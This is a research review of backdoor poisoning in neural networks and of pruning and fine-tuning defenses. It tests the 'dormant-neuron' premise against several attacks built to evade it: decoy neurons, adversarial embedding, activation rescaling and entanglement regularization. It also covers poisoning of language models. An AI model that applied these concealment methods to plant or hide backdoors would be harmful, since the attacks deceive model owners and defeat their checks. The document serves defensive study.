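# Evidence that backdoor triggers share neurons with clean features in trained networks

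## The dormant-neuron premise and how pruning uses it

A backdoor in a neural network is planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, a particular pair of sunglasses or a phrase in a prompt. The model works as its owner expects on clean inputs, which lack the trigger, and gives the output the attacker chose on triggered inputs. The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data by adding the trigger to some examples and giving them the wrong label, without changing the training procedure. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines backdoor poisoning similarly.

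Researchers usually judge backdoor attacks and defenses by clean accuracy, the share of clean inputs the model gets right, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's output. A successful attack keeps both high, while a successful defense lowers the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) describe these two measures as the common standard for evaluating backdoor repairs.

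Planting a backdoor can take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger string. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. Testing only clean inputs will not reveal the backdoor, and an owner who does not know the trigger cannot test for it directly. That leaves looking inside the network, and one early idea was to look at the neurons that seem to do nothing.

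A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple function. In most image networks that function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images when this work began, "neuron" here means one output channel of a layer, which is the map of activations that one filter produces as it slides across the layer's input. A neuron is dormant if its activation is zero or close to zero on clean inputs. Pruning a neuron deletes it, so later layers receive nothing from it.

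### What BadNets found

NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They first imagined an attacker who could change the network's architecture. This attacker would add a second network that detects the trigger and a merging layer that overrides the original network's output whenever the detector fires. In their attack setting, the customer fixes the architecture, so they asked whether training on poisoned data would build such a detector into the customer's network.

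Something like this seems to have happened in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner of the image, and the poisoned labels moved each digit up by one. The network gave the poisoned label on more than 99% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was no worse than that of a network trained only on clean data. When Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters, some appeared to detect only the trigger. This is a favorable case, though, because that corner is always dark in clean images, which makes the trigger about as easy to distinguish from ordinary content as a trigger can be.

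The traffic-sign network was harder to analyze. It used Faster R-CNN, a larger system that finds and classifies objects in photographs, and the triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers found no dedicated filters like those in the digit network. They thought this was partly because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may assemble its trigger detector gradually over several layers. However, when they compared average activations over clean and triggered images in the last convolutional layer, they saw three distinct groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. The other neurons behaved the same with or without it.

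A later experiment in the same paper bears on how silent those neurons were on clean signs. Gu and colleagues multiplied the incoming weights of the three groups by factors of up to 100, then retrained the network's final layers to recognize Swedish signs. They expected the backdoor to grow stronger and clean accuracy to stay roughly the same. At the highest factor, accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 30.8%, as they had hoped, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%. So the neurons were probably doing something on clean inputs, at least after the scaling. This is only a hint, because they had chosen the neurons using American signs, and because multiplying a neuron's weights can activate it if only its bias had been keeping its output at zero.

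The finding fit what engineers already knew about idle neurons. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) measured how often neurons output zero in an unattacked copy of VGG-16, a widely used image network. Neurons in its last convolutional layer did so 93% of the time on average. By deleting such neurons from two layers and retraining, they removed more than half of the network's parameters without losing accuracy. This suggests that a large network has spare capacity, and training on poisoned examples could use some of it for a backdoor.

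### Pruning by clean activation

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned the observation into a defense. They reasoned that a network which learns the attacker's task on top of its own must have had spare capacity, and that a defender who removes the spare capacity may remove the backdoor with it. The defender needs the trained network and a set of clean, labeled inputs. Neither the trigger nor the poisoned training data is necessary. The procedure is short:

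1. Run the clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy again. If it is still above a limit chosen in advance, return to step 2; otherwise stop.

They chose the last convolutional layer because later layers represent each feature with few neurons, so deleting one neuron there changes the network's behavior more.

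In practice, pruning goes through three phases. At first, neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate changes, because the lowest-ranked neurons respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger. Next, the defender deletes neurons that fire for the trigger but not for clean inputs, and the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the deletions reach neurons that the real task needs, clean accuracy drops, and the defender stops. The defender sees only clean accuracy, so cannot tell when the second phase begins or ends. The defense therefore works only if the ranking leads the defender to delete the neurons that carry the backdoor before those the task needs.

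Liu and colleagues tested pruning on reproductions of three published attacks, none of which was designed to hide the backdoor inside the network. The face network was trained to recognize 1,283 people, and its poisoned training set showed 180 of them wearing the trigger sunglasses, labeled as the target. For the spoken-digit network, they added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones. For the traffic-sign network, they added a copy of every training image with the trigger and a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives attack success before and after pruning. The defender stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by about 4 percentage points.

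| Task | Network | Trigger | Attacker's output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | DeepID | Sunglasses | One chosen person | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | AlexNet | Noise pattern | The next digit up | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | Faster R-CNN | Post-it note | Any wrong class | 98% | 35% |

The backdoors in all three networks stopped working abruptly once the defender had pruned between 68% and 82% of the last convolutional layer, and clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point. Most of the layer was therefore expendable, and the defender had a wide margin for error.

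Part of the remaining 35% attack success rate on traffic signs may have nothing to do with the backdoor. That attack has no target class, so any mistake on a triggered sign counts as a success. Liu and colleagues computed the rate as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs, so it will be above zero if the Post-it note lowers the pruned network's accuracy for any reason. Still, *BadNets* reported three groups of trigger-only neurons in the same type of network under the same type of attack. If the trigger had worked only through such neurons, pruning should have reduced the rate further.

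NIST still lists pruning among the ways to clean a backdoored model, and Song and colleagues still test fine-pruning, the 2018 paper's combination of pruning with brief retraining on clean data, against newer repairs. But the wide margin has not carried over to every network. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), deleting only the least active 3.5% of neurons in a vision transformer, an image network built on the design behind language models, lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points. The comparison is loose, since the transformer experiment ranked neurons from all twelve blocks and the 2018 experiments pruned a single layer. Still, a defender who has to stop at 3.5% can only remove a backdoor whose neurons are among the least active 3.5%.

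### Dormancy, localization and separability

The dormant-neuron premise is the assumption that neurons dormant on clean inputs carry the backdoor, so pruning them removes it with little loss of clean accuracy. This combines three claims that can be true or false independently, and later experiments have different implications for each.

Dormancy is the claim that the neurons carrying the backdoor are silent on clean inputs. The 2018 rule depends entirely on this claim because it ranks neurons only by their activation on clean inputs. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, showed that dormant neurons in current language models can carry a backdoor. That does not establish that ordinary poisoning, with no step meant to hide the backdoor, puts it in dormant neurons. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, applied the same ranking and the same 4-point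 limit to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, after poisoning them through the training data alone. Attack success was unchanged in three of six cases and fell by at most 28 points in the others. They attribute this to the trigger having ended up in neurons that also do normal work.

Localization is the claim that a small set of neurons carries the backdoor, whether or not those neurons are dormant. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of poisoned language models, treats this as a hypothesis and traces it to the 2018 paper. The 2018 results give it limited support, because the defender had deleted more than two thirds of a layer by the time a backdoor failed, and one cannot tell from the attack success rate whether five of those neurons mattered or fifty. A defender who accepts localization but not dormancy can still prune, given another way to find the right neurons. *Robust Backdoor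 Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) contrasts the 2018 method, which assumes that inactive neurons are the backdoor's, with a later one that assumes the backdoor's neurons are those sensitive to adversarial noise.

Separability is the claim that the defender can remove the neurons carrying the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy, and it is the property the defender ultimately cares about. Strict dormancy guarantees it, because removing a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input does not change the network's output on those inputs. But separability does not require dormancy, since a neuron can be active on clean inputs and still be removable if other neurons duplicate its function.

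A small average loss in accuracy can also make a backdoor look separable from clean features when one class has been badly damaged. Song and colleagues used fine-pruning to repair a network with a *BadNets* backdoor, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Attack success fell to 3.7% and clean accuracy dropped by only 0.55 points, but the worst-hit class lost 16 points. With 100 equally large classes, a 16-point loss in one lowers the average by only 0.16 points. Ranking neurons by average activation could itself cause this kind of damage, because a neuron that fires strongly for only one class has a low average and may sit near the bottom of the list, beside neurons that never fire.

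### An example with three neurons

A toy network shows how one claim can be true without another. Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons with activations h1, h2 and h3, and the network picks whichever of two classes, A or B, has the higher score, or logit. The score for A is h1, and the score for B is h2 + h3. A clean input of class A produces the activations (2, 1, 0), so A scores 2 and B scores 1. A clean input of class B produces (1, 2, 0), which reverses the scores. If the test set holds equal numbers of both, clean accuracy is 100% and the average activations are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the 2018 rule would delete the third neuron first.

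The attacker wants the network to classify inputs of class A as B when they contain the trigger. Here are three ways a trigger can cause this, with the result of pruning h3 in each case.

| Effect of the trigger | Activations | A score | B score | Output | Output after pruning h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 to h3 | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 4 | B | A |
| Adds 3 to h2 | (2, 4, 0) | 2 | 4 | B | B |
| Lowers h1 to 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | B | B |

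When the trigger adds 3 to h3, the premise holds in full. Only h3 carries the backdoor, and it is inactive on clean inputs, so deleting it doesn't change the network's output on them.

If the trigger adds 3 to h2 instead, the scores are still 2 against 4, so someone who sees only the output can't tell the two cases apart. The backdoor is still localized, because it depends on a single neuron. But h2 is a shared neuron, which also helps to recognize class B on clean inputs. Pruning h3 has no effect. Pruning h2 removes the backdoor, since the triggered input now scores 2 against 0 and is classified as A. But a clean input of class B now scores 1 against 0 and is also classified as A. Clean accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 50%, with all the errors on class B.

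If the trigger instead lowers h1 to 0, a search for neurons that it activates finds nothing, because no neuron starts firing or fires more strongly. No single deletion repairs this network, although the trigger changes only one neuron. Deleting h1 makes every clean input of class A score 0 against 1, so the network gives the attacker's answer even without the trigger. Deleting h2 leaves the triggered input tied at 0 against 0 and also stops the network from recognizing class B.

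Liu and colleagues noted that a backdoor does not need its own neuron, because a ReLU neuron can output any number from zero upward and the backdoor can lie in how strongly the neuron fires. They added that a backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. They made both points after building an attack on their own defense that forces clean and triggered inputs to use the same neurons.

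## The 2018 pruning-aware attack on face, speech and traffic-sign networks

Pruning worked on the ordinary backdoors because clean inputs barely activated the neurons that carried them. Liu and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could fit the clean task and the backdoor onto the same neurons, so that ranking neurons by clean activation would no longer help a defender find the backdoor. Their method for doing this is the pruning-aware attack.

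The attacker first trains the network on clean data, then removes the neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, and then trains the remaining network on poisoned data. If the reduced network is too small to learn both the original task and the backdoor, the attacker restores a neuron and tries again.

The customer has fixed the architecture, so the attacker must restore the deleted neurons before delivering the network. The attacker keeps their weights but lowers their biases so that they stay inactive on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues call these neurons decoys. A defender who prunes the neurons with the lowest average activations deletes the decoys first, which leaves the backdoor intact because it never used them. The decoys don't reveal the attack either, since an honestly trained network would also contain dormant neurons with the same weights.

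This design is a more direct test of whether a backdoor needs its own neurons than studying an ordinary backdoor would be. Finding trigger-only neurons after ordinary poisoning shows where training put the backdoor, but not whether it could have gone elsewhere. In the pruned network, the backdoor has to use neurons that the clean task already uses, so if the network still learns both tasks, the backdoor doesn't need separate neurons.

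All three networks learned both the clean task and the backdoor. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on clean and triggered inputs, and the two kinds of input activated the same remaining neurons. The attack confined activity in the last convolutional layer to about 3% of neurons in the traffic-sign network and 15% (roughly 38 of 256) in the speech network.

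Sharing neurons between the backdoor and the clean task made little difference to performance on faces and speech, where clean accuracy was within half a point of the ordinary attack's figures and attack success was within one point. The traffic-sign network did somewhat worse. Liu and colleagues describe its clean accuracy as unchanged, but their results table gives 82.0% against 84.9% for the ordinary attack, and attack success was 90% against 99%. Both tasks were also confined to a smaller share of a layer in this network than in the other two, so it may have been short of capacity.

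### What pruning did to the shared neurons

Average activations show only that the same neurons fire on clean and triggered inputs. A neuron can fire on triggered inputs without contributing to the attacker's output. Pruning is a better test because it shows how removing a neuron affects both clean and backdoor behavior.

In the face network, pruning beyond the decoy neurons at first lowered clean accuracy without changing the attack success rate. Clean accuracy was already below 23% by the time the attack weakened. In the speech network, clean accuracy and attack success fell gradually together. Reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55 points under the pruning-aware attack, compared with about 4 points under the ordinary attack. In the traffic-sign network, clean accuracy fell while attack success stayed high.

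The speech result is roughly what one would expect if the same neurons served both tasks. The face result is harder to interpret, because the first active neurons pruned evidently mattered for recognizing people but hardly at all for the backdoor. One possible reason is that telling 1,283 people apart takes many neurons while detecting one pair of sunglasses takes few, and those few may be among the most active. Many neurons in the face network could then respond to both clean and backdoored inputs but contribute mainly to one task, which is a weaker form of sharing than contributing substantially to both.

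The backdoor neurons in these networks are clearly not dormant on clean inputs. The backdoor is, if anything, more localized than before, since the traffic-sign backdoor now lies within 3% of the layer. Deleting neurons in order of clean activation did not separate the backdoor from clean behavior, but a different order might have, so it is still unclear whether the two can be separated.

### Suppression and strength of activation

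The trigger could activate the backdoor by suppressing the shared neurons or by making them fire more strongly, just as triggers lower h1 and raise h2 in the three-neuron example. Liu and colleagues suggested both mechanisms, but the 2018 experiments do not establish which one occurred.

Later studies of other backdoored networks found signs of the second. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that backdoor poisoning produces abnormally large activations, and weakens backdoors by capping activations at limits learned from a few clean images. *UNIT* (2024) compared activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images in a ResNet-18, a common image network, and found that the neurons responsible for the backdoor had much higher activations on the triggered images. In an unattacked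 network, activations on the two sets looked the same.

Neither result shows that the neurons were shared. A neuron that is inactive on clean inputs and fires only for the trigger would produce the same gap, and a cap would weaken its response too. Coding by strength would be supported by a neuron that clean inputs clearly use and the trigger activates even more strongly. A cap also cannot counter suppression, because it cannot reactivate a neuron that the trigger has silenced.

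### Fine-pruning as the reply

Liu and colleagues considered a defender who responds to the pruning-aware attack by also retraining the network a little, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning continues training from the attacker's weights on clean data, usually with a low learning rate, which keeps each update small. Fine-tuning their networks took a few minutes to converge, whereas training AlexNet from scratch can take more than six days.

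They expected fine-tuning alone to fail against an ordinary backdoor, and the reason is visible in the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. Let z be a neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, and a its output after the ReLU. For an incoming weight w that multiplies an input x, the gradient of the clean loss L is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · x if z > 0, and 0 if z < 0.

If z is negative on every clean input, the gradient is zero on all of them. The gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to a, so it is also zero. Gradient descent on clean data therefore leaves the dormant neuron's weights as the attacker set them.

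Pruning deletes backdoor neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. In a network with decoys, pruning removes the decoys, but the neurons that carry the backdoor are active on clean inputs, so their gradients are generally not zero and fine-tuning on clean data changes their weights. Fine-pruning combines the two steps to address both backdoors in dormant neurons and backdoors that share neurons with clean features.

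The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, in percent.

| Network | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
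| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning completely or nearly removed the face and speech backdoors under both attacks, and it never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign figures are again harder to judge because that attack has no target class.

Liu and colleagues also framed the choice as a game. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, both as fractions, and the attacker wants it as low as possible. For speech, the utilities are:

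| Defender's choice | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

Fine-pruning is better for the defender against either attack. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should choose the ordinary attack, but on speech the pruning-aware attack leaves the defender worse off, at 0.468 compared with 0.555. The advice fits traffic signs, where the same subtraction gives −0.064 for the ordinary attack and 0.453 for the pruning-aware one. On faces the choice makes no difference.

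They also write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against the pruning-aware attack. That is true for faces and roughly true for traffic signs, but on speech the attack still succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning and never after fine-pruning. This gap is a problem for their explanation of why fine-pruning works. If pruning had removed only decoys, which are inactive on both clean and backdoored inputs, it would not have changed the network's output, and retraining should have given about the same result with or without it. Perhaps the defender pruned some of the shared neurons after the decoys, and retraining on clean data then restored only the clean task. In that case, pruning helped remove the backdoor, an effect they credit to retraining.

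### Does clean retraining reach shared neurons?

If the argument is right, fine-tuning alone should leave the ordinary backdoors mostly intact and weaken the pruning-aware ones. The traffic-sign results fit this prediction, with attack success after fine-tuning at 92% for the ordinary attack and 42% for the pruning-aware one. The speech results go slightly the other way, at 44% and 52%. On faces, fine-tuning completely removed the ordinary backdoor, which should have mostly survived.

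Even the traffic-sign result has another possible explanation. The pruning-aware network started with lower clean accuracy and gained 5.2 points during fine-tuning, while the ordinary one gained 0.8. A network with more left to learn probably changes more, and larger changes could disrupt a backdoor whichever neurons it uses.

There are several possible reasons for the face result. The gradient calculation covers only the dormant neuron's own weights, but fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, so the trigger may no longer activate the neuron. A neuron whose average activation is only close to zero may also fire on a few clean faces, which would then update its weights. The learning rate matters as well. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that higher rates removed backdoors faster, almost at once at a rate of 0.1, but also reduced clean accuracy somewhat.

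The argument also has a gap on the side of shared neurons, because changing a neuron's weights need not weaken the backdoor. Write g_clean for the gradient of the loss on clean inputs and g_backdoor for the gradient of the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's labels. A small step of size η on clean data changes the backdoor loss by approximately

−η (g_clean · g_backdoor).

A dormant neuron's weights contribute nothing to this product, while a shared neuron's weights can add a positive or negative amount. Clean training reinforces the backdoor if the product is positive, but raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor if it is negative.

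*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language-model backdoor whose gradients aligned well with the clean task's stayed at 100% attack success after clean fine-tuning, while an ordinary backdoor fell to 70%. Alignment, measured at the last layer's token representations, was positive for both (0.60 for the first and 0.20 for the second), so its sign alone does not predict whether a backdoor will persist.

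Liu and colleagues also noted that a backdoor would survive fine-pruning if the attacker's weights lay near a backdoored local minimum of the clean loss, a point where no small change to the weights improves clean performance. They could not rule this out, and suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, later concluded that ordinary fine-tuning fails for a similar reason, because it does not move backdoor-related neurons out of the local minimum. According to the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), their measurements show that fine-tuning barely changes the sizes of the weights. On this account, a neuron can be fully active on clean inputs and still contribute to the backdoor after fine-tuning.

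The most direct challenge to the 2018 argument uses the same sunglasses trigger. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) trained the face backdoor with different hyper-parameters (training settings such as learning rate and batch size). Garg had also co-written the fine-pruning paper. The training included no step to hide the backdoor, but the neurons that carried it were now active on clean faces too. The 2018 argument implies that retraining on clean data should reach such neurons, but after fine-pruning the attack still succeeded 96% of the time, with clean accuracy at 97.2%.

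That figure depends heavily on how much accuracy the defender will give up. In *NNoculation*, Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2020), a group that includes all three 2018 authors, report fine-pruning a network with a sunglasses backdoor and identical starting figures. Attack success was 30% afterward, but clean accuracy fell from 97.9% to 91.4%. In several backdoored networks, they found that clean and triggered inputs excited the same neurons, and that pruning those neurons lowered clean accuracy in a way retraining could not reverse. Their own defense skips pruning and retrains on clean images with added noise, at a high learning rate. Before deployment, this reduced the sunglasses attack's success rate to 35%, with clean accuracy at 94.2%.

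Evidence from hidden representations, the activation vectors a layer produces, also counts against the argument. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) poisoned ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small photographs, and varied the share of poisoned training images. Fine-tuning worked when that share was 10% or more. At 1% and 0.5%, it lowered the average success rate of four attacks only from 90% to 74%.

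In plots of one attack's representations just before the final classifier, triggered images formed their own cluster at 10% poisoning. At 1%, they were mixed with clean images of the target class and stayed mixed after fine-tuning. Replacing the classifier with random weights and retraining only the layers before it reduced average attack success to 15% and lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. The plots show whole representations and do not measure which neurons were shared. Still, of the two backdoors, ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the one that looked more entangled with clean features.

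In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied several backdoors on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each backdoor, they found the four neurons that contributed most to the target class on triggered images, then ranked those neurons by how much the network used them on 20,000 clean images. For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, the four neurons were in about the bottom 1% of neurons. For Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, they were around the 21st percentile.

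Fine-tuning removed WaNet completely but left Blend at 99.9%, and adding pruning made almost no difference to either. Clean accuracy fell by about 8 points in both cases. Under the 2018 argument, fine-tuning should have had more trouble with WaNet than with Blend. However, both sets of neurons rank low, so this doesn't compare a dormant backdoor with a fully shared one.

Lee and colleagues also built backdoors that use neurons more active on clean images. They tested these backdoors with distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the old one's outputs on clean images. Attack success in the new network was about 95% or higher, against less than 1% for the ordinary backdoors. Using clean features helped the backdoors survive, but the test does not isolate the effect of shared neurons. The trigger patterns also occur naturally in some clean images, so the new network can learn the backdoor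 from those images.

### Three convolutional networks and one layer

The 2018 attack shows that a backdoor can work without dormant neurons in one layer of each of three networks. Liu and colleagues point out that all three are convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and that their defense might not work on other designs. They measured and pruned only the last convolutional layer. The speech network also has four earlier convolutional layers and two later hidden layers, any of which could contain neurons that respond only to the trigger. In the *BadNets* digit network, the filters that seemed to detect the trigger were in the first layer.

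The attacker in these experiments also controls all of training and can set weights by hand. Someone who can only slip altered examples into a training set cannot delete neurons first and restore them later. The 2018 measurements support the dormant-neuron premise for that weaker attacker, because after ordinary poisoning of the face and speech networks, triggered inputs activated neurons that clean inputs left dormant. Veldanda and Garg's sunglasses network is a counterexample, produced by changing only the hyper-parameters.

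## Attacks trained to make clean and triggered inputs look alike inside the network

Liu and colleagues' attacker chose by hand which neurons the backdoor could use. An attacker who controls training can instead add a loss term that penalizes differences between the hidden representations of clean and triggered inputs. Several defenses look for these differences and usually find them. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that a wide range of poisoning attacks separate the two sets of representations, but also showed that an attacker can suppress this separation using only the poisoned data.

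This kind of penalty acts on the neurons' outputs and does not directly control which neurons the backdoor depends on, so evidence that the backdoor shares neurons with clean features again has to come from pruning.

### Pruning by activation gap

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, faced a different pruning rule from the 2018 one. The defender first reconstructs the trigger, then records each neuron's average activation on clean inputs and on triggered inputs. If c_n and b_n are these two averages for neuron n, the defender deletes neurons in decreasing order of

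|c_n − b_n|

and stops when the backdoor no longer works.

This rule does not assume that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs. A neuron that is active on clean inputs still ranks high if the trigger changes its activation a lot, including when the trigger silences it. However, the defender needs a good copy of the trigger. Tan and Shokri supplied the real one, which is the best case for the defense.

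The trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel white square in the corner of the image, added to 5% of the training images. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary poisoning, pruning by activation gap removed the backdoor completely, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

### Training against a discriminator

Tan and Shokri call their main attack adversarial embedding. It treats the network as two parts: H, the layers up to a chosen hidden layer, and C, the layers after it. A small second network, the discriminator D, receives the representation H(x) and guesses whether the input x contained the trigger. Let B(x) be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the discriminator to minimize its own classification loss,

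L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)),

and adjusts the backdoored network to minimize

L(C(H(x)), y) − λ L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where y is the correct label for a clean input and the attacker's label for a triggered one. Because of the minus sign, the network's loss falls when the discriminator makes more errors, and λ sets the weight of this effect. A neuron that fires only for the trigger would make triggered inputs easy to distinguish from clean ones, so training discourages such neurons.

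On VGG with CIFAR-10, the defender now had to reduce clean accuracy to 20% (random guessing gives 10%) to remove the backdoor completely, although attack success declined as clean accuracy fell. Tan and Shokri did not retrain the pruned network on clean data, so the result applies only to pruning on its own.

The backdoor and the clean task may have come to share neurons. But the training also shrinks the gaps that the ranking depends on, so the defender may have been deleting neurons in nearly random order. Random deletion eventually ruins any network, including one whose backdoor has a few neurons of its own. Comparing the pruning curve with one for random deletion would help separate the two explanations, but Tan and Shokri don't show one.

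Evading the pruning defense took 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, but evading defenses that filter the training data took only 30. Those defenses discard training examples with unusual representations and train a new network on the rest. With DenseNet, another image network, on CIFAR-10, one such filter reduced attack success to 1.1% after ordinary poisoning. After 30 epochs of adversarial embedding, it missed 63% of the poisoned images, and attack success in the new network was 97.3%. So representations can be mixed enough to defeat a filter well before the attack can withstand pruning. This is plausible because the filters use summaries of the whole layer, and a few neurons can still respond very differently to clean and triggered inputs without changing those summaries much.

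A working attack must leave some difference between the representations of triggered and clean inputs, because the later layers C receive only the representation. If triggered images had exactly the same distribution of representations as clean images of all ten classes, C would assign the target label to about 10% of each, and the attack would fail. The discriminator can use this remaining difference, since it is trained to distinguish triggered inputs from clean inputs of all classes.

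The pruning result comes from a single network, partly because two of the ordinary poisoned networks already resisted this kind of pruning, so they could not serve as controls.

### Rescaling the backdoor neurons

Tan and Shokri also built a targeted variant, which exploits the ranking more directly. The attacker poisons a network in the ordinary way, runs the pruning defense on it until clean accuracy has fallen by 8%, and treats the deleted neurons as the backdoor neurons. A second round of training then pushes each of these neurons toward k times its original activation, where k is a very small number, and keeps all other neurons as they were. The gap shrinks by the same factor:

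|k c_n − k b_n| = k |c_n − b_n|.

Later layers can compensate by multiplying the weak signal back up, so the network can go on computing the same thing.

The three-neuron network from earlier shows why this training doesn't make the backdoor share a neuron with clean features. When the trigger adds 3 to h3, the average activations are (1.5, 1.5, 0) on clean inputs and (2, 1, 3) on triggered inputs of class A. The gaps are 0.5, 0.5 and 3, so the defender deletes h3 first. If the attacker divides h3 by 100 and changes the score for B to h2 + 100·h3, every output stays the same, but the gap for h3 falls to 0.03 and the defender starts with h1 or h2. Deleting either one halves clean accuracy and leaves the backdoor intact. Only the backdoor uses h3, as before.

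The real network behaved similarly. For DenseNet on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, pruning by activation gap removed the ordinary backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by about 8%. With k set to 0.00001, the same defense made clean accuracy collapse and raised attack success, because deleting clean neurons left the backdoor signal relatively stronger. Tan and Shokri note that adversarial embedding withstood pruning noticeably less well than this variant.

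The targeted variant is the weaker evidence of overlap, though, because a misleading ranking explains the whole result. It may not even protect against the 2018 rule. A neuron scaled down to almost nothing has a very low average activation on clean inputs, so the rule would delete it early.

### Entanglement regularization and its ablation

Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, compared triggered images only with clean images of the target class, which avoids the conflict in the discriminator's objective. In their attack, a generator network produces a different trigger for each image, changing a small share of the pixel values by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The generator and the classifier train together on the loss

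L_cls + α (f_clean − f_trig)² + β L_num.

L_cls is the classification loss on clean and triggered images, and L_num counts the changed pixels. The middle term, the entanglement regularization, is small only when the hidden representation of each triggered image, f_trig, is close to f_clean, the average representation of clean images in the target class.

The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on ResNet-18 networks trained on GTSRB and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits sorted into eight classes by three attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. Clean accuracy on both was within about half a point of a normally trained network's. Pruning with the 2018 rule lowered clean accuracy and attack success together on both datasets, and no amount of pruning weakened the backdoor without also lowering clean accuracy.

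The study is valuable for its ablation, in which Zhong and colleagues set α to zero and retrained the CelebA network without the entanglement term. This time the two curves diverged. Deleting 504 neurons lowered clean accuracy by only about 3 points but cut attack success to 23.46%. ResNet-18 has 512 neurons in its last layer before the classifier, so the remaining eight were enough for nearly all of the clean task, and most of the backdoor was in the other 504. Some of the remaining 23% attack success may be ordinary error, since the network has only eight classes and misclassifies about a fifth of clean images.

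This comparison is the closest these studies come to a controlled test of the dormant-neuron premise. The two networks have the same architecture, data, kind of trigger and pruning rule, but the attacker trained one of them with an extra loss term. The premise roughly holds without that term, but pruning by clean activation fails when it is added, so the backdoor evidently no longer depends on neurons that clean inputs leave inactive. The result does not seem to depend on a careful choice of α, because values of 0.5 and 1 gave results similar to those for 0.3, the value used in the main experiments.

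The comparison covers only one dataset and doesn't isolate the term's effect on the classifier. The generator trains on the same loss, so removing the term also changes the triggers. With the term, the generator may learn pixel changes that activate the target class's own neurons, much as the trigger raises h2 in the three-neuron example. The trigger and clean features would still share neurons, but the trigger's design would be part of the reason.

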